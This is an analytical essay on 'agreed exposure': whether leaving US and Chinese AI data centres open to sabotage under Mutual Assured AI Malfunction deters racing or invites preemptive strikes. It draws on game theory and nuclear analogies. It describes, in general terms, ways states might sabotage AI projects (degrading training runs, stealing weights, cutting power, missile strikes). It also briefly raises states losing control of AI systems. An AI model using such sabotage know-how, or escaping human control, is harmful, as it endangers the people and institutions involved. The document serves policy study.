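# Crisis stability when AI sites are left exposed by agreement

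## What agreed exposure is and what crisis stability means

Companies train the most capable AI models at a few very large data centres, which are above ground and visible to satellites. Some strategists want rival states, above all the United States and China, to promise each other not to bury, fortify or hide their largest AI sites, so that each could disable the other's if the other sought decisive superiority. *Agreed exposure* means such a mutual promise. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where the two Cold War superpowers came to regard their shared vulnerability as a source of safety. The main worry about it also comes from nuclear strategy. In a crisis, a government may decide to destroy its rival's exposed sites for fear that the rival will strike first. *Crisis stability* means that neither side would gain by attacking first in a crisis.

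### The sites and what they hold

The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, was the largest AI data centre in operation in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts of electricity. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, came next at about 946 megawatts, and the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had about 824. San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates these capacities from satellite pictures, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site may run below its capacity, and its operator may divide the chips among many jobs instead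 of devoting them all to one model.

Sites of this size are new. Epoch AI also compares sites by computing power, measured in equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028 if construction goes to plan.

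Putting up buildings like these in secret would take unusual effort. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes tracking their construction through satellite imagery, public permits and other open sources, and an intelligence service can presumably see a good deal more. Most of the sites in Epoch's database are in the United States. That may remain so, because President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

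*Compute* means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the sites that house and power those chips. A *training run* is the period of computation, often months long, that produces a model. The chips process enormous quantities of text and other data in small batches, and after each batch they adjust a very large set of numbers, the *model weights*, so that the model's predictions improve a little. Once the run is over, the weights are the model, and the company can copy them like any other file and use them at another site. An attack on a site during a run therefore interrupts the project, but by a month after the run, the model may already have been copied elsewhere.

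### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for keeping such sites open to attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state racing to build superintelligence would endanger its rivals, either by losing control of the system or by using it to dominate them, so the rivals would have reason to stop the project. The paper calls the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper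 argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position because sabotage is easier than protection.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange possible acts of sabotage as a ladder, with each rung more visible and more dangerous than the one below.

| Rung | What the rival state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about the project, its staff and its sites |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights, or secretly degrades a training run or its hardware |
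| Overt sabotage | Carries out a cyberattack that plainly damages a data centre, its code or its power supply |
| Physical attack | Strikes a data centre or the power plant that feeds it |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI |

They hope states will stay near the bottom of the ladder. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want governments to get better at disrupting projects by other means. They also want rivals to explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that the victim of a limited attack on one project does not mistake it for the start of a war. They point out that training runs often fail without interference, which gives cover to a saboteur on the lower rungs. But because sabotage can look like an ordinary failure, a government may also suspect sabotage where there was only a fault.

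The paper discusses its suggestion of an agreement only briefly. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone can protect a giant data centre. They write that no existing defence can protect a surface site from hypersonic missiles, and that an underground site could take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. They also worry that a government that hears its rival is building a bunker may conclude that the rival has begun a bid for dominance, whether or not the bunker would work. They therefore recommend "formal understandings" not to pursue such fortifications, and compare them with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles.

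That wording covers only fortification. Agreed exposure also includes a promise not to hide sites, which is closer to another of their recommendations, that rivals open data centres to some form of inspection. They cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. They suggest that inspectors could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, so that the latter could be spared from attack. They also recommend that states build large data centres far from cities and keep AI chips away from smugglers. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

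The paper describes AI compute as heavily concentrated in large data centres, but Epoch AI warns that the smaller sites missing from its own list may together use a significant amount of power. A promise that covered only the largest data centres would leave out these smaller sites. Agreed exposure is also narrower than MAIM. A government could believe that the threat of sabotage already restrains its rivals and see no need to sign anything. It could also promise not to build bunkers without conceding that anyone has a right to attack, just as neither superpower conceded a right to launch missiles when it gave up most of its defences against them.

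### First strikes, and the householder and the burglar

Two states have crisis stability if neither would do better by attacking first when tension rises, so even bitter rivals can have it. It depends on the *first-strike advantage*, which is how much better off a state is if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. Suppose two states each depend on one large training site. A state that strikes first sets its rival back and keeps its own project going, at least until the rival retaliates. If it waits and the rival strikes, its own project is set back instead. The gap between these outcomes can be wide even if the state would much rather that nobody struck. In a crisis, a government that does not want war may therefore still attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise.

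Strategists distinguish two motives for striking first. A state makes a *preemptive strike* because it believes the other side is about to attack. Israel's air assault on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example, although historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. A state makes a *preventive strike* to stop a rival from growing stronger, when it expects no immediate attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to halt its rise, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

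The sabotage central to MAIM is preventive. A state sabotages a rival's *capability dash*, an all-out attempt to reach a decisive AI lead before rivals can respond, because it fears a future loss of position more than an imminent attack. But once two rivals both have exposed sites, and each knows that the other has plans to disable them, preemption also becomes possible. A government might then strike only because it thought its own site was about to be hit.

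The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how that can happen in chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks that the householder means to shoot, or that the householder will shoot because he expects the burglar to. The householder can reason the same way, and each further layer of suspicion gives both men another reason to fire. Either could truthfully say afterwards that he shot in self-defence, although the other man would have fired only for the same reason. Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*, and he built a mathematical model to find out when such suspicions lead to an attack.

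The story depends on three conditions. The first shot has to disable the other man, because shooting first would gain very little if he could be counted on to fire back just as well. Neither man can check what the other intends, and neither has time to talk. Changing any of these conditions would make the room safer, even if the two men trusted each other no more than before.

### Why nuclear powers came to accept vulnerability

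In the 1950s American bombers stood on a limited number of airfields, and Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, warned that a surprise attack could destroy most of them on the ground. Both superpowers were in the position of the two men in the dark, since a side that waited might lose the means to reply. Over the next decade they moved much of their striking power into hardened silos and submarines, which no attacker could expect to destroy all at once. When each side could absorb an attack and still ruin the other's cities, a first strike offered little. Defending the cities then began to look dangerous. A state with good missile defences might hope to strike first and stop the few missiles that came back, and a rival that foresaw this would have reason to build more missiles or to fire earlier. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile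 Treaty of 1972 the two governments gave up nationwide missile defences, and the treaty held until the United States withdrew in 2002. Their populations served as *hostages*, the strategists' term for something valuable that its owner leaves open to attack to give himself a reason to behave. Although the treaty has ended, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed its underlying conclusion in November 2026, when Global Times reported their statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

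However, while the superpowers left their cities exposed, they spent heavily to protect their weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI sites as cities when they compare a bunker for a data centre with a missile defence. But a site in the middle of a capability dash could also be where a state is making its decisive weapon, which would make it much more like a bomber on an open runway. Much of the disagreement over agreed exposure is about which comparison fits.

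### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The United States and China have planned talks on AI but have no agreement on exposure. After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the outcomes in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). They include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The list uses the phrase "strategic stability" to describe relations in general, and it contains no commitment on hardening, hiding or exposing AI sites. The White House text, which appears beside the Chinese one in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differs mainly in using "super intelligence",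 President Trump's preferred name for AI.

Nothing reported by late November had changed that. Shortly before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) said the dialogue was meant to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a further understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even if both sides keep to it, it requires only that a person take part in the decision to strike, and a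 person can still strike first out of fear, as Schelling's householder might.

Bessent made clear that the competition would continue. At a press conference the same day, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times, which cited CBS News. Suppose two governments that see the contest in those terms agreed to leave their largest AI sites exposed to attack by each other. Would that exposure keep the peace by deterring each from racing for a decisive lead, or would it make a first strike so easy that one of them would launch it in a crisis?

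## The case that exposure keeps the peace

Supporters of exposure argue that it makes a threat that would exist anyway more orderly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state to try to stop a rival's capability dash whether or not an agreement exists. If they are right, refusing to leave sites exposed would not prevent sabotage. Governments would still prepare it, but with poor information about the rival's project and no shared idea of what would provoke an attack, so they would be more likely to act in panic.

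The fullest defence of this starting point is Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which replies to critics and appeared in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that an American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands would need little persuading to act, because their job already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. Critics warn of attacks launched on bad intelligence or after a sudden breakthrough, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They add that a state with a weak AI programme might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Exposure would leave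 such a state with options short of war.

The argument depends on governments believing that a decisive lead is possible. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics, doubt that it is, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A government that shared Wildeford and Delaney's doubts would have little reason to sabotage anyone, with or without an agreement.

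### Why a state would not rush a project that rivals can disable

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a payoff table to set out the reasoning of people who want their country to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. The numbers below show how well one state does, and higher is better.

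| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the state does better by racing. The rival faces the same numbers, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this reasoning. They think theft of models, sabotage and missile strikes make it harder to turn a lead into domination, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which is no better than mutual restraint. They also warn that only the order of the numbers matters, and this applies to the calculation that follows too.

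Suppose a state races alone, and *p* is the probability that its rival's sabotage stops it. If the sabotage fails, the state gets 4. If it succeeds, the state has wasted its money and made an enemy, so it gets 1. Its average payoff is 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*, which falls below the 3 it would get by holding back once *p* exceeds one third. A threat of sabotage could therefore deter a state from racing even if the sabotage would probably fail. Agreed exposure is meant to raise *p* and make sure both governments know it is high.

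Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and colleagues object that a state that halts its own programme loses as much as a state whose programme a rival destroys. In the example, a state would then get 3 whether its dash failed or it held back. Racing would give 4 − *p* on average, which is better than 3 unless sabotage is certain to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing under threat leaves a state worse off than stopping, because it would have to spend heavily on protection at the expense of research, and its rivals would respond more harshly the longer it continued. They also think that if rivals threatened to sabotage an intelligence recursion in particular, a state might choose a less dangerous method even if it kept racing.

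Much therefore depends on what a state would lose in a failed dash. The loss would be small if the state could rebuild within months, but large if it had angered every other major power and spent a large part of its budget on equipment that was then ruined.

### Why a bunker would alarm a rival

A state could try to escape this threat by building underground. But if that took three to five times as long, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate, a site that could open on the surface in two years would take six to ten. The delay matters because the largest sites are growing so fast. Even if the computing power of the largest site doubled only every fourteen months, half the recent pace, a bunker designed to match the largest surface site but finished four years after it would open with about a tenth of the computing power of the largest site at that time.

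Hendrycks and Khoja add that large data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. They argue that protecting a project against a major power in the near term would make it much less competitive. Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to secrecy in an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years to achieve, and that American companies would lose many of their researchers, since a sizeable share are Chinese citizens. He also thought such security would make relations between the powers less stable.

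If a bunker is such a poor investment, a rival will wonder why anyone would build one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardened its project while refusing transparency and negotiations would give others "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. A bunker would also set a deadline. The rival can still disable the project during construction but may not be able to once the bunker is finished, so a government unsure of the builder's intentions would have to decide whether to attack before then. A promise not to build bunkers would remove that deadline, and if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about what bunkers cost, states would give up little by making it.

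Some protection, however, is harmless and even desirable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from getting the technology, yet weak enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere. An agreement would have to define that range, or each side might treat the other's ordinary precautions as the start of a dash.

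### Why waiting would be safe

Suppose a government receives an uncertain report that its rival has begun a dash. If the rival's site is hidden, or about to be buried under concrete, the government may think it must act at once or lose its chance. If the government can see the site and knows it could disable it as easily next month as today, it can look for better evidence, ask the rival for an explanation, or do nothing. The rival also has time to show that the report was wrong. The argument does not require either side to trust the other, since each can rely on its own ability to act later.

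Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They describe an arrangement they call "Threat of Sabotage", in which rivals hold AI at low levels by threatening to interfere with one another's projects, though they do not recommend relying on sabotage. For the arrangement to be stable, each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and have enough ability to sabotage it. Each must also be able to detect a dangerous project and respond within the *breakout time*, the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level.

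An agreement could include monitoring arrangements like those of the Open Skies Treaty, as Barnett and Scher suggest. They ask whether states might also ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling some of their data centres and chip factories. Suppose a government needs two months to notice a dash, another month to decide what to do and two weeks to act. If the breakout time is a year, it can wait more than eight months before starting any of this, but if the breakout time is a month, waiting is unsafe however exposed the site is. David Abecassis, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

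The payoffs in the table also show how reliable sabotage must be for a state to hold back while its rival races. If the state races too, it gets 2. If it holds back and relies on sabotage, it gets 3 when the sabotage works and 0 when it fails, or 3*p* on average. Relying on sabotage is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. Sabotage must therefore be more reliable to reassure a waiting state than to deter a racing one, which gives supporters a reason to want an explicit promise of exposure. The required probability would be higher if the waiting state expected retaliation, which this calculation leaves out.

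Exposure might also calm a government that feared an attack on its own sites. States do not normally keep missiles and cyber units in data centres, so a state that lost its largest data centre could still disable its attacker's largest one. A government that knows this has less reason to strike first than one that could lose all its bombers on the ground.

It is less certain that rivals can see enough. Hendrycks said in the interview that nobody could build a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert in secret, because satellites would show it and people would notice if several hundred top researchers vanished. That is persuasive about buildings, but it is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. Barnett and Scher point out that a danger could come from a small amount of further training on an existing model, which rivals would struggle to detect in time or prevent. Rendall,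 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that governments can count planes and missiles but cannot easily count AI capabilities, and that current ways of measuring them are imprecise. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest while dangerous projects need a very large site for a long time.

### Sparing both sides the missiles

A government that decided to act might not have to fire anything. Supporters hope it would use the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder, and Hendrycks called missile strikes "pretty needless" in the interview, since a state could disable a data centre by interrupting its electricity supply. He wants data centres far from cities so that the interruption would not also affect the public. He compared this with the nuclear powers' decision to aim at each other's military bases instead of their cities.

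There is some evidence that sites are open to this kind of interference. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that drew on conversations with national security officials and data centre operators. One conversation concerned a failed attack on a component of an American company's data centre, which would have put the whole facility out of action for months if it had succeeded. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely caused severe damage to their intended targets, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces.

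Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect defences to improve. A large AI project might use its own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in its software, and better surveillance might make covert sabotage very hard. If projects became immune to both cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". In their example, a government wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To uphold deterrence, the government considers firing missiles at it, which would risk nuclear escalation.

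This supports exposure because it shows what could happen if less escalatory forms of sabotage stopped working. But it also shows the risk of writing the agreement too narrowly. If the two sides promised only not to bury or hide their sites, their companies could keep improving digital security until the only way left to sabotage a site was a missile strike, the most dangerous kind of attack.

To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree to remain open to cyberattack or some other limited interference. Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like, but do not offer an answer. They also doubt that sabotage can be repeated indefinitely, because the victim of each attack may learn to block the method used.

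### Preemption instead of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the conditions that made mutual assured destruction work. According to Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, these include a clear red line, since a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a very high likelihood that the victim will retaliate with devastating effect. A state whose training run fails may not know that anyone attacked it, let alone who did.

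Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They describe it as "AI preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project when it sees the project as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. The threat works without attribution, because a state that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start, whoever would disrupt it. It also does not require a secure second strike, meaning forces that could survive an attack and hit back. They add that mutual assured destruction has lasted even though its assumptions have come under strain, and that MAIM needs to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

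This answers the objection about retaliation, but it gives up much of what made nuclear deterrence stable in a crisis. A secure second strike makes the threat of punishment credible, and it also lets a government wait out a possible false alarm, because it could still respond if the alarm turned out to be real. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may find that its rival already has superintelligence and that it can no longer respond. The argument therefore depends on the claim that waiting is safe, and so on how much each side can see and how reliably it can act.

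Giving up attribution also has a drawback. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use limited sabotage to communicate growing discomfort with a rival's project, but a victim that does not know who attacked it cannot understand the message and might blame the wrong country. Anonymous sabotage may frighten a state out of a dash, but the victim must be able to recognise an attack that is meant as a warning.

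A state that strikes a data centre over what its rival may be able to do next year is acting preventively rather than preemptively. Hendrycks and Khoja blur the difference by arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. If so, a government may strike in what it considers self-defence while its rival believes the two countries are at peace.

The rival would then have to decide whether to hit back. *Superintelligence Strategy* and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* both leave room for sabotage without war, so the victim would have to tolerate some of it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting as they grasp how dangerous superintelligence would be. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues (2022) had suggested a different form of deterrence, in which rival AI powers could coexist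 fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. The two ideas conflict, because the more a state fears retaliation for sabotage, the less its own threat of sabotage can do to stop a dash.

An agreement could remove at least one source of danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it, and they worry about officials who have not been told of it. A signed agreement, explained to both countries' armed forces, would be a good way to inform such officials. It would not settle whether a threat to strike early is safer than an unrestrained race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell which carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a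 crisis". Barnett and Scher think the threat of sabotage would slow AI development, but they rate its risk of war as high, the same rating they give to an American national project that races for dominance.

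## The case that exposure invites attack

Critics of MAIM doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state, and they also fear that governments would carry out the threat too early. Both could be right, since a state might ignore the threat and so provoke the attack. A promise to leave sites exposed makes them easier to disable, which makes the threat more believable but also makes it easier for a frightened government to attack. Most of the critics wrote about MAIM in general, so some of their objections need adjusting before they apply to a signed promise.

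### Whether a state that races has anything more to lose

Rehman's objection that a state loses as much by stopping as by being sabotaged comes from *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), which he wrote with his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr.

A little algebra shows when they are right. Let *g* be what a state gains from a successful dash and *c* what it loses if sabotage ruins the dash, both compared with holding back. If sabotage works with probability *p*, the state's average gain from racing is *g*(1 − *p*) − *cp*, so the threat deters only if *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *c*). Rehman and colleagues in effect set *c* at zero, and then no value of *p* is high enough. In the earlier example *g* was 1 and *c* was 2, so the threshold was one third. If *g* were 8 and *c* stayed at 2, the threshold would be four fifths.

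The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, expects governments to see the prize as enormous. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a state that thinks it must choose between lasting dominance and subjugation will not stop because a rival threatens to delay it. MIRI doubts that sabotage can do much more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to the last undamaged copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments, the two sides have commonly sabotaged each other in secret and carried on more slowly, although MIRI admits that it has seen only a few such games. It concludes that a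 government would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, or general hostilities, to deter a determined rival.

Delay may be enough, however, if the rivals are close. The danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, so a six-month setback would matter a great deal to a country that was only six months ahead. MIRI also grants that cautious leaders might hold back from a project that would probably fail, even if its average payoff were favourable.

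Mazarr also argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a good objection to a threat against a whole national AI industry, but it is weaker if a dash depends on one or two giant sites that the owner has promised to leave exposed. The claim that giving up is as bad as failing is strongest where the prize looks enormous and the victim can rebuild quickly.

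### Striking on a guess

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also worried about governments that would act. Mazarr recalls their warning that nobody could tell when a rival's project had reached the critical point. Each government would watch the other with growing suspicion, and the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

MIRI gives reasons to expect poor information. Even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding weaknesses in software, and a finished model can improve a good deal when they train it further or connect it to new tools. A foreign government knows even less, which is the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

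MIRI also found the MAIM proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. But a government cannot convincingly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. A negotiated agreement does better than MAIM alone on this point, because governments could consent to inspections as part of the agreement.

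Hendrycks and Khoja are right that this uncertainty comes from the race itself. But the same uncertain report is more dangerous when the government reading it has an easy target and a plan ready to attack it. A government that knew its rival's sites were well protected might file the report away because it could do little in response.

How often such reports would tempt anyone to strike depends on what leaders believe about AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a long series of small and uneven advances. If he is right and governments see this, no single report will look like a last chance to act, which weakens his own warning about a hair trigger. He writes that neither government seems to expect a sudden and decisive loss. Trump's remark in November 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests that a leader can talk in those terms anyway. The danger of premature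 strikes is therefore real, but it grows as leaders come to believe that one side can win the race decisively.

### What nuclear deterrence had

Wildeford and Delaney's complaint about retaliation and attribution is part of a longer list. Wildeford's article names seven features that made mutual assured destruction work. A government can see a nuclear attack coming in time to respond, and enough of its weapons will survive to do so. The attacker cannot intercept them reliably. The weapons are inert, so nobody is likely to lose control of them, and both sides understand all of this in advance. Wildeford and Delaney find each of these features absent or doubtful in AI sabotage. A project might be hidden, and sabotage might fail. A state could also lose control of an AI system that it never meant to use for domination.

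They add that a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Promises not to harden or hide sites would not prevent this. But a vague limit can still discourage people from approaching it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney himself points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and that Russia is probably more careful as a result.

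A defender of MAIM answered the rest in a comment under Wildeford's article. The commenter correctly noted that a state would know who had fired missiles at its data centre, and that losing the data centre would not generally stop it from sabotaging the attacker's. However, the commenter conceded that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence.

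Mazarr makes a deeper criticism, which the reply about attribution does not address. He argues that Cold War stability came from each side's inability to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM relies on early strikes to keep order. The United States had no reason to destroy Moscow except as punishment, so Moscow could serve as a hostage. But it would want to destroy the data centre behind a Chinese capability dash even if there were nothing to punish, because doing so would remove what it feared.

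In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller includes deliberate vulnerability among the ways a state might reassure its rivals, but says it works only if they believe they could hurt the state badly enough to make it behave. Nuclear powers had no choice about being vulnerable, because physics makes missiles very hard to stop, whereas AI companies would have to stay vulnerable on purpose. Mueller doubts this would be simple in the United States, where several private firms own the sites and much of the industry could replace what an attacker destroyed.

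This criticism still holds, and it applies more strongly to agreed exposure than to MAIM in general. An agreement could copy the vulnerability of the nuclear age without the feature that made a first strike pointless.

### Three things that would have to be true

Delaney later broke the case for MAIM into three premises and gave his own probability for each. He assumed for simplicity that the United States leads in AI and China does the sabotage.

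| Premise | For | Against | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research, and Chinese intelligence would probably notice | Many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, and even superintelligence may not defeat nuclear deterrence | About 70% |
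| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | Americans want to avoid nuclear war more than they want dominance, and China might slow down too | The United States might think China was bluffing, or carry on at protected or scattered sites | About 60% |

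Delaney multiplies the probabilities of the three premises to estimate a chance of about 25 per cent that sabotage, or the threat of it, will hold back American AI in this way. He treats the premises as largely independent, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. His estimate is an informed guess about a situation that has never occurred.

The cases in which MAIM fails matter more for crisis stability than the total does. On Delaney's figures, there is a 42 per cent chance (70 per cent of 60 per cent) that China both fears for its power and sabotages the American project. The United States refuses to back down in two fifths of those cases, or about 17 per cent of all cases. A refusal need not mean war, but war is most likely to begin in these cases.

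An agreement could raise or lower that figure. Suppose exposure made sabotage easier and raised the probability that a fearful China would attack from 60 to 80 per cent. If American willingness to back down stayed the same, the chance of an attack followed by a refusal would rise from 17 to about 22 per cent. If the agreement also raised the chance of backing down to 80 per cent, the chance of an attack followed by a refusal would fall to about 11 per cent. Supporters could reasonably hope for this greater willingness to back down, because the United States could no longer carry on in a bunker and China would have accepted limits of its own. Delaney himself thinks a Chinese offer to slow down would make American leaders more willing to settle.

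Much therefore depends on whether a government that signed the agreement in calm times would still accept sabotage when it came under attack. Delaney warns that accepting it could make the government look weak and strengthen the politicians who wanted to escalate. Critics have good reason to doubt that having signed the agreement would be enough to prevent this, since the public would see a foreign attack on an American company.

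### When only the political cost remains

Agreed exposure also raises a problem of its own, because two states would deliberately make attack cheaper at the same time. Mueller explains that defenders usually try to discourage an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, but that this works only if attacking is also expensive. If an attack costs almost nothing, a government has little reason not to try it, even when it will probably fail. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI targets require very little investment, whereas almost everything in conventional war is expensive.

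Hardening and concealment still discourage an attack when trust collapses, because they do not depend on goodwill. A state that gives them up relies mainly on the political consequences to deter an attack, including diplomatic damage, the anger of allies and the victim's response.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much difference this could make. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival's dash succeeded, and *q* is its estimate of the probability that the dash will succeed unless it strikes. Before any agreement, a strike has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the dash and brings a loss of 30, of which 20 is military and 10 political. Striking is better than doing nothing if half of 100*q* is more than 30, so *q* must exceed 60 per cent. After the agreement, the strike's chance of success is 90 per cent and the military loss falls to 5, so *q* need only exceed about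 17 per cent. If alarm about the rival then spreads to the public and to allies, and the political loss falls from 10 to 4, the threshold drops to 10 per cent. Fear therefore pushes the government towards a strike both by raising *q* and by lowering the threshold.

Some evidence outside the arithmetic also supports this. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines what creates pressure for such attacks, and the newsletter Import AI interprets it to mean that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a series of games, in which the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition sharper and less stable. The results of such a model depend on the payoffs its author chooses, so they support the direction of the effect but are weak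 evidence of its size.

Supporters reply, with good reason, that the calculation compares striking now with never striking, and leaves out the option of waiting, which exposure is meant to make safe. A government that can safely wait should do so even if *q* is well above the threshold. The objection therefore fails when there is plenty of time, but it applies when a government believes that AI-driven research could put its rival out of reach within weeks.

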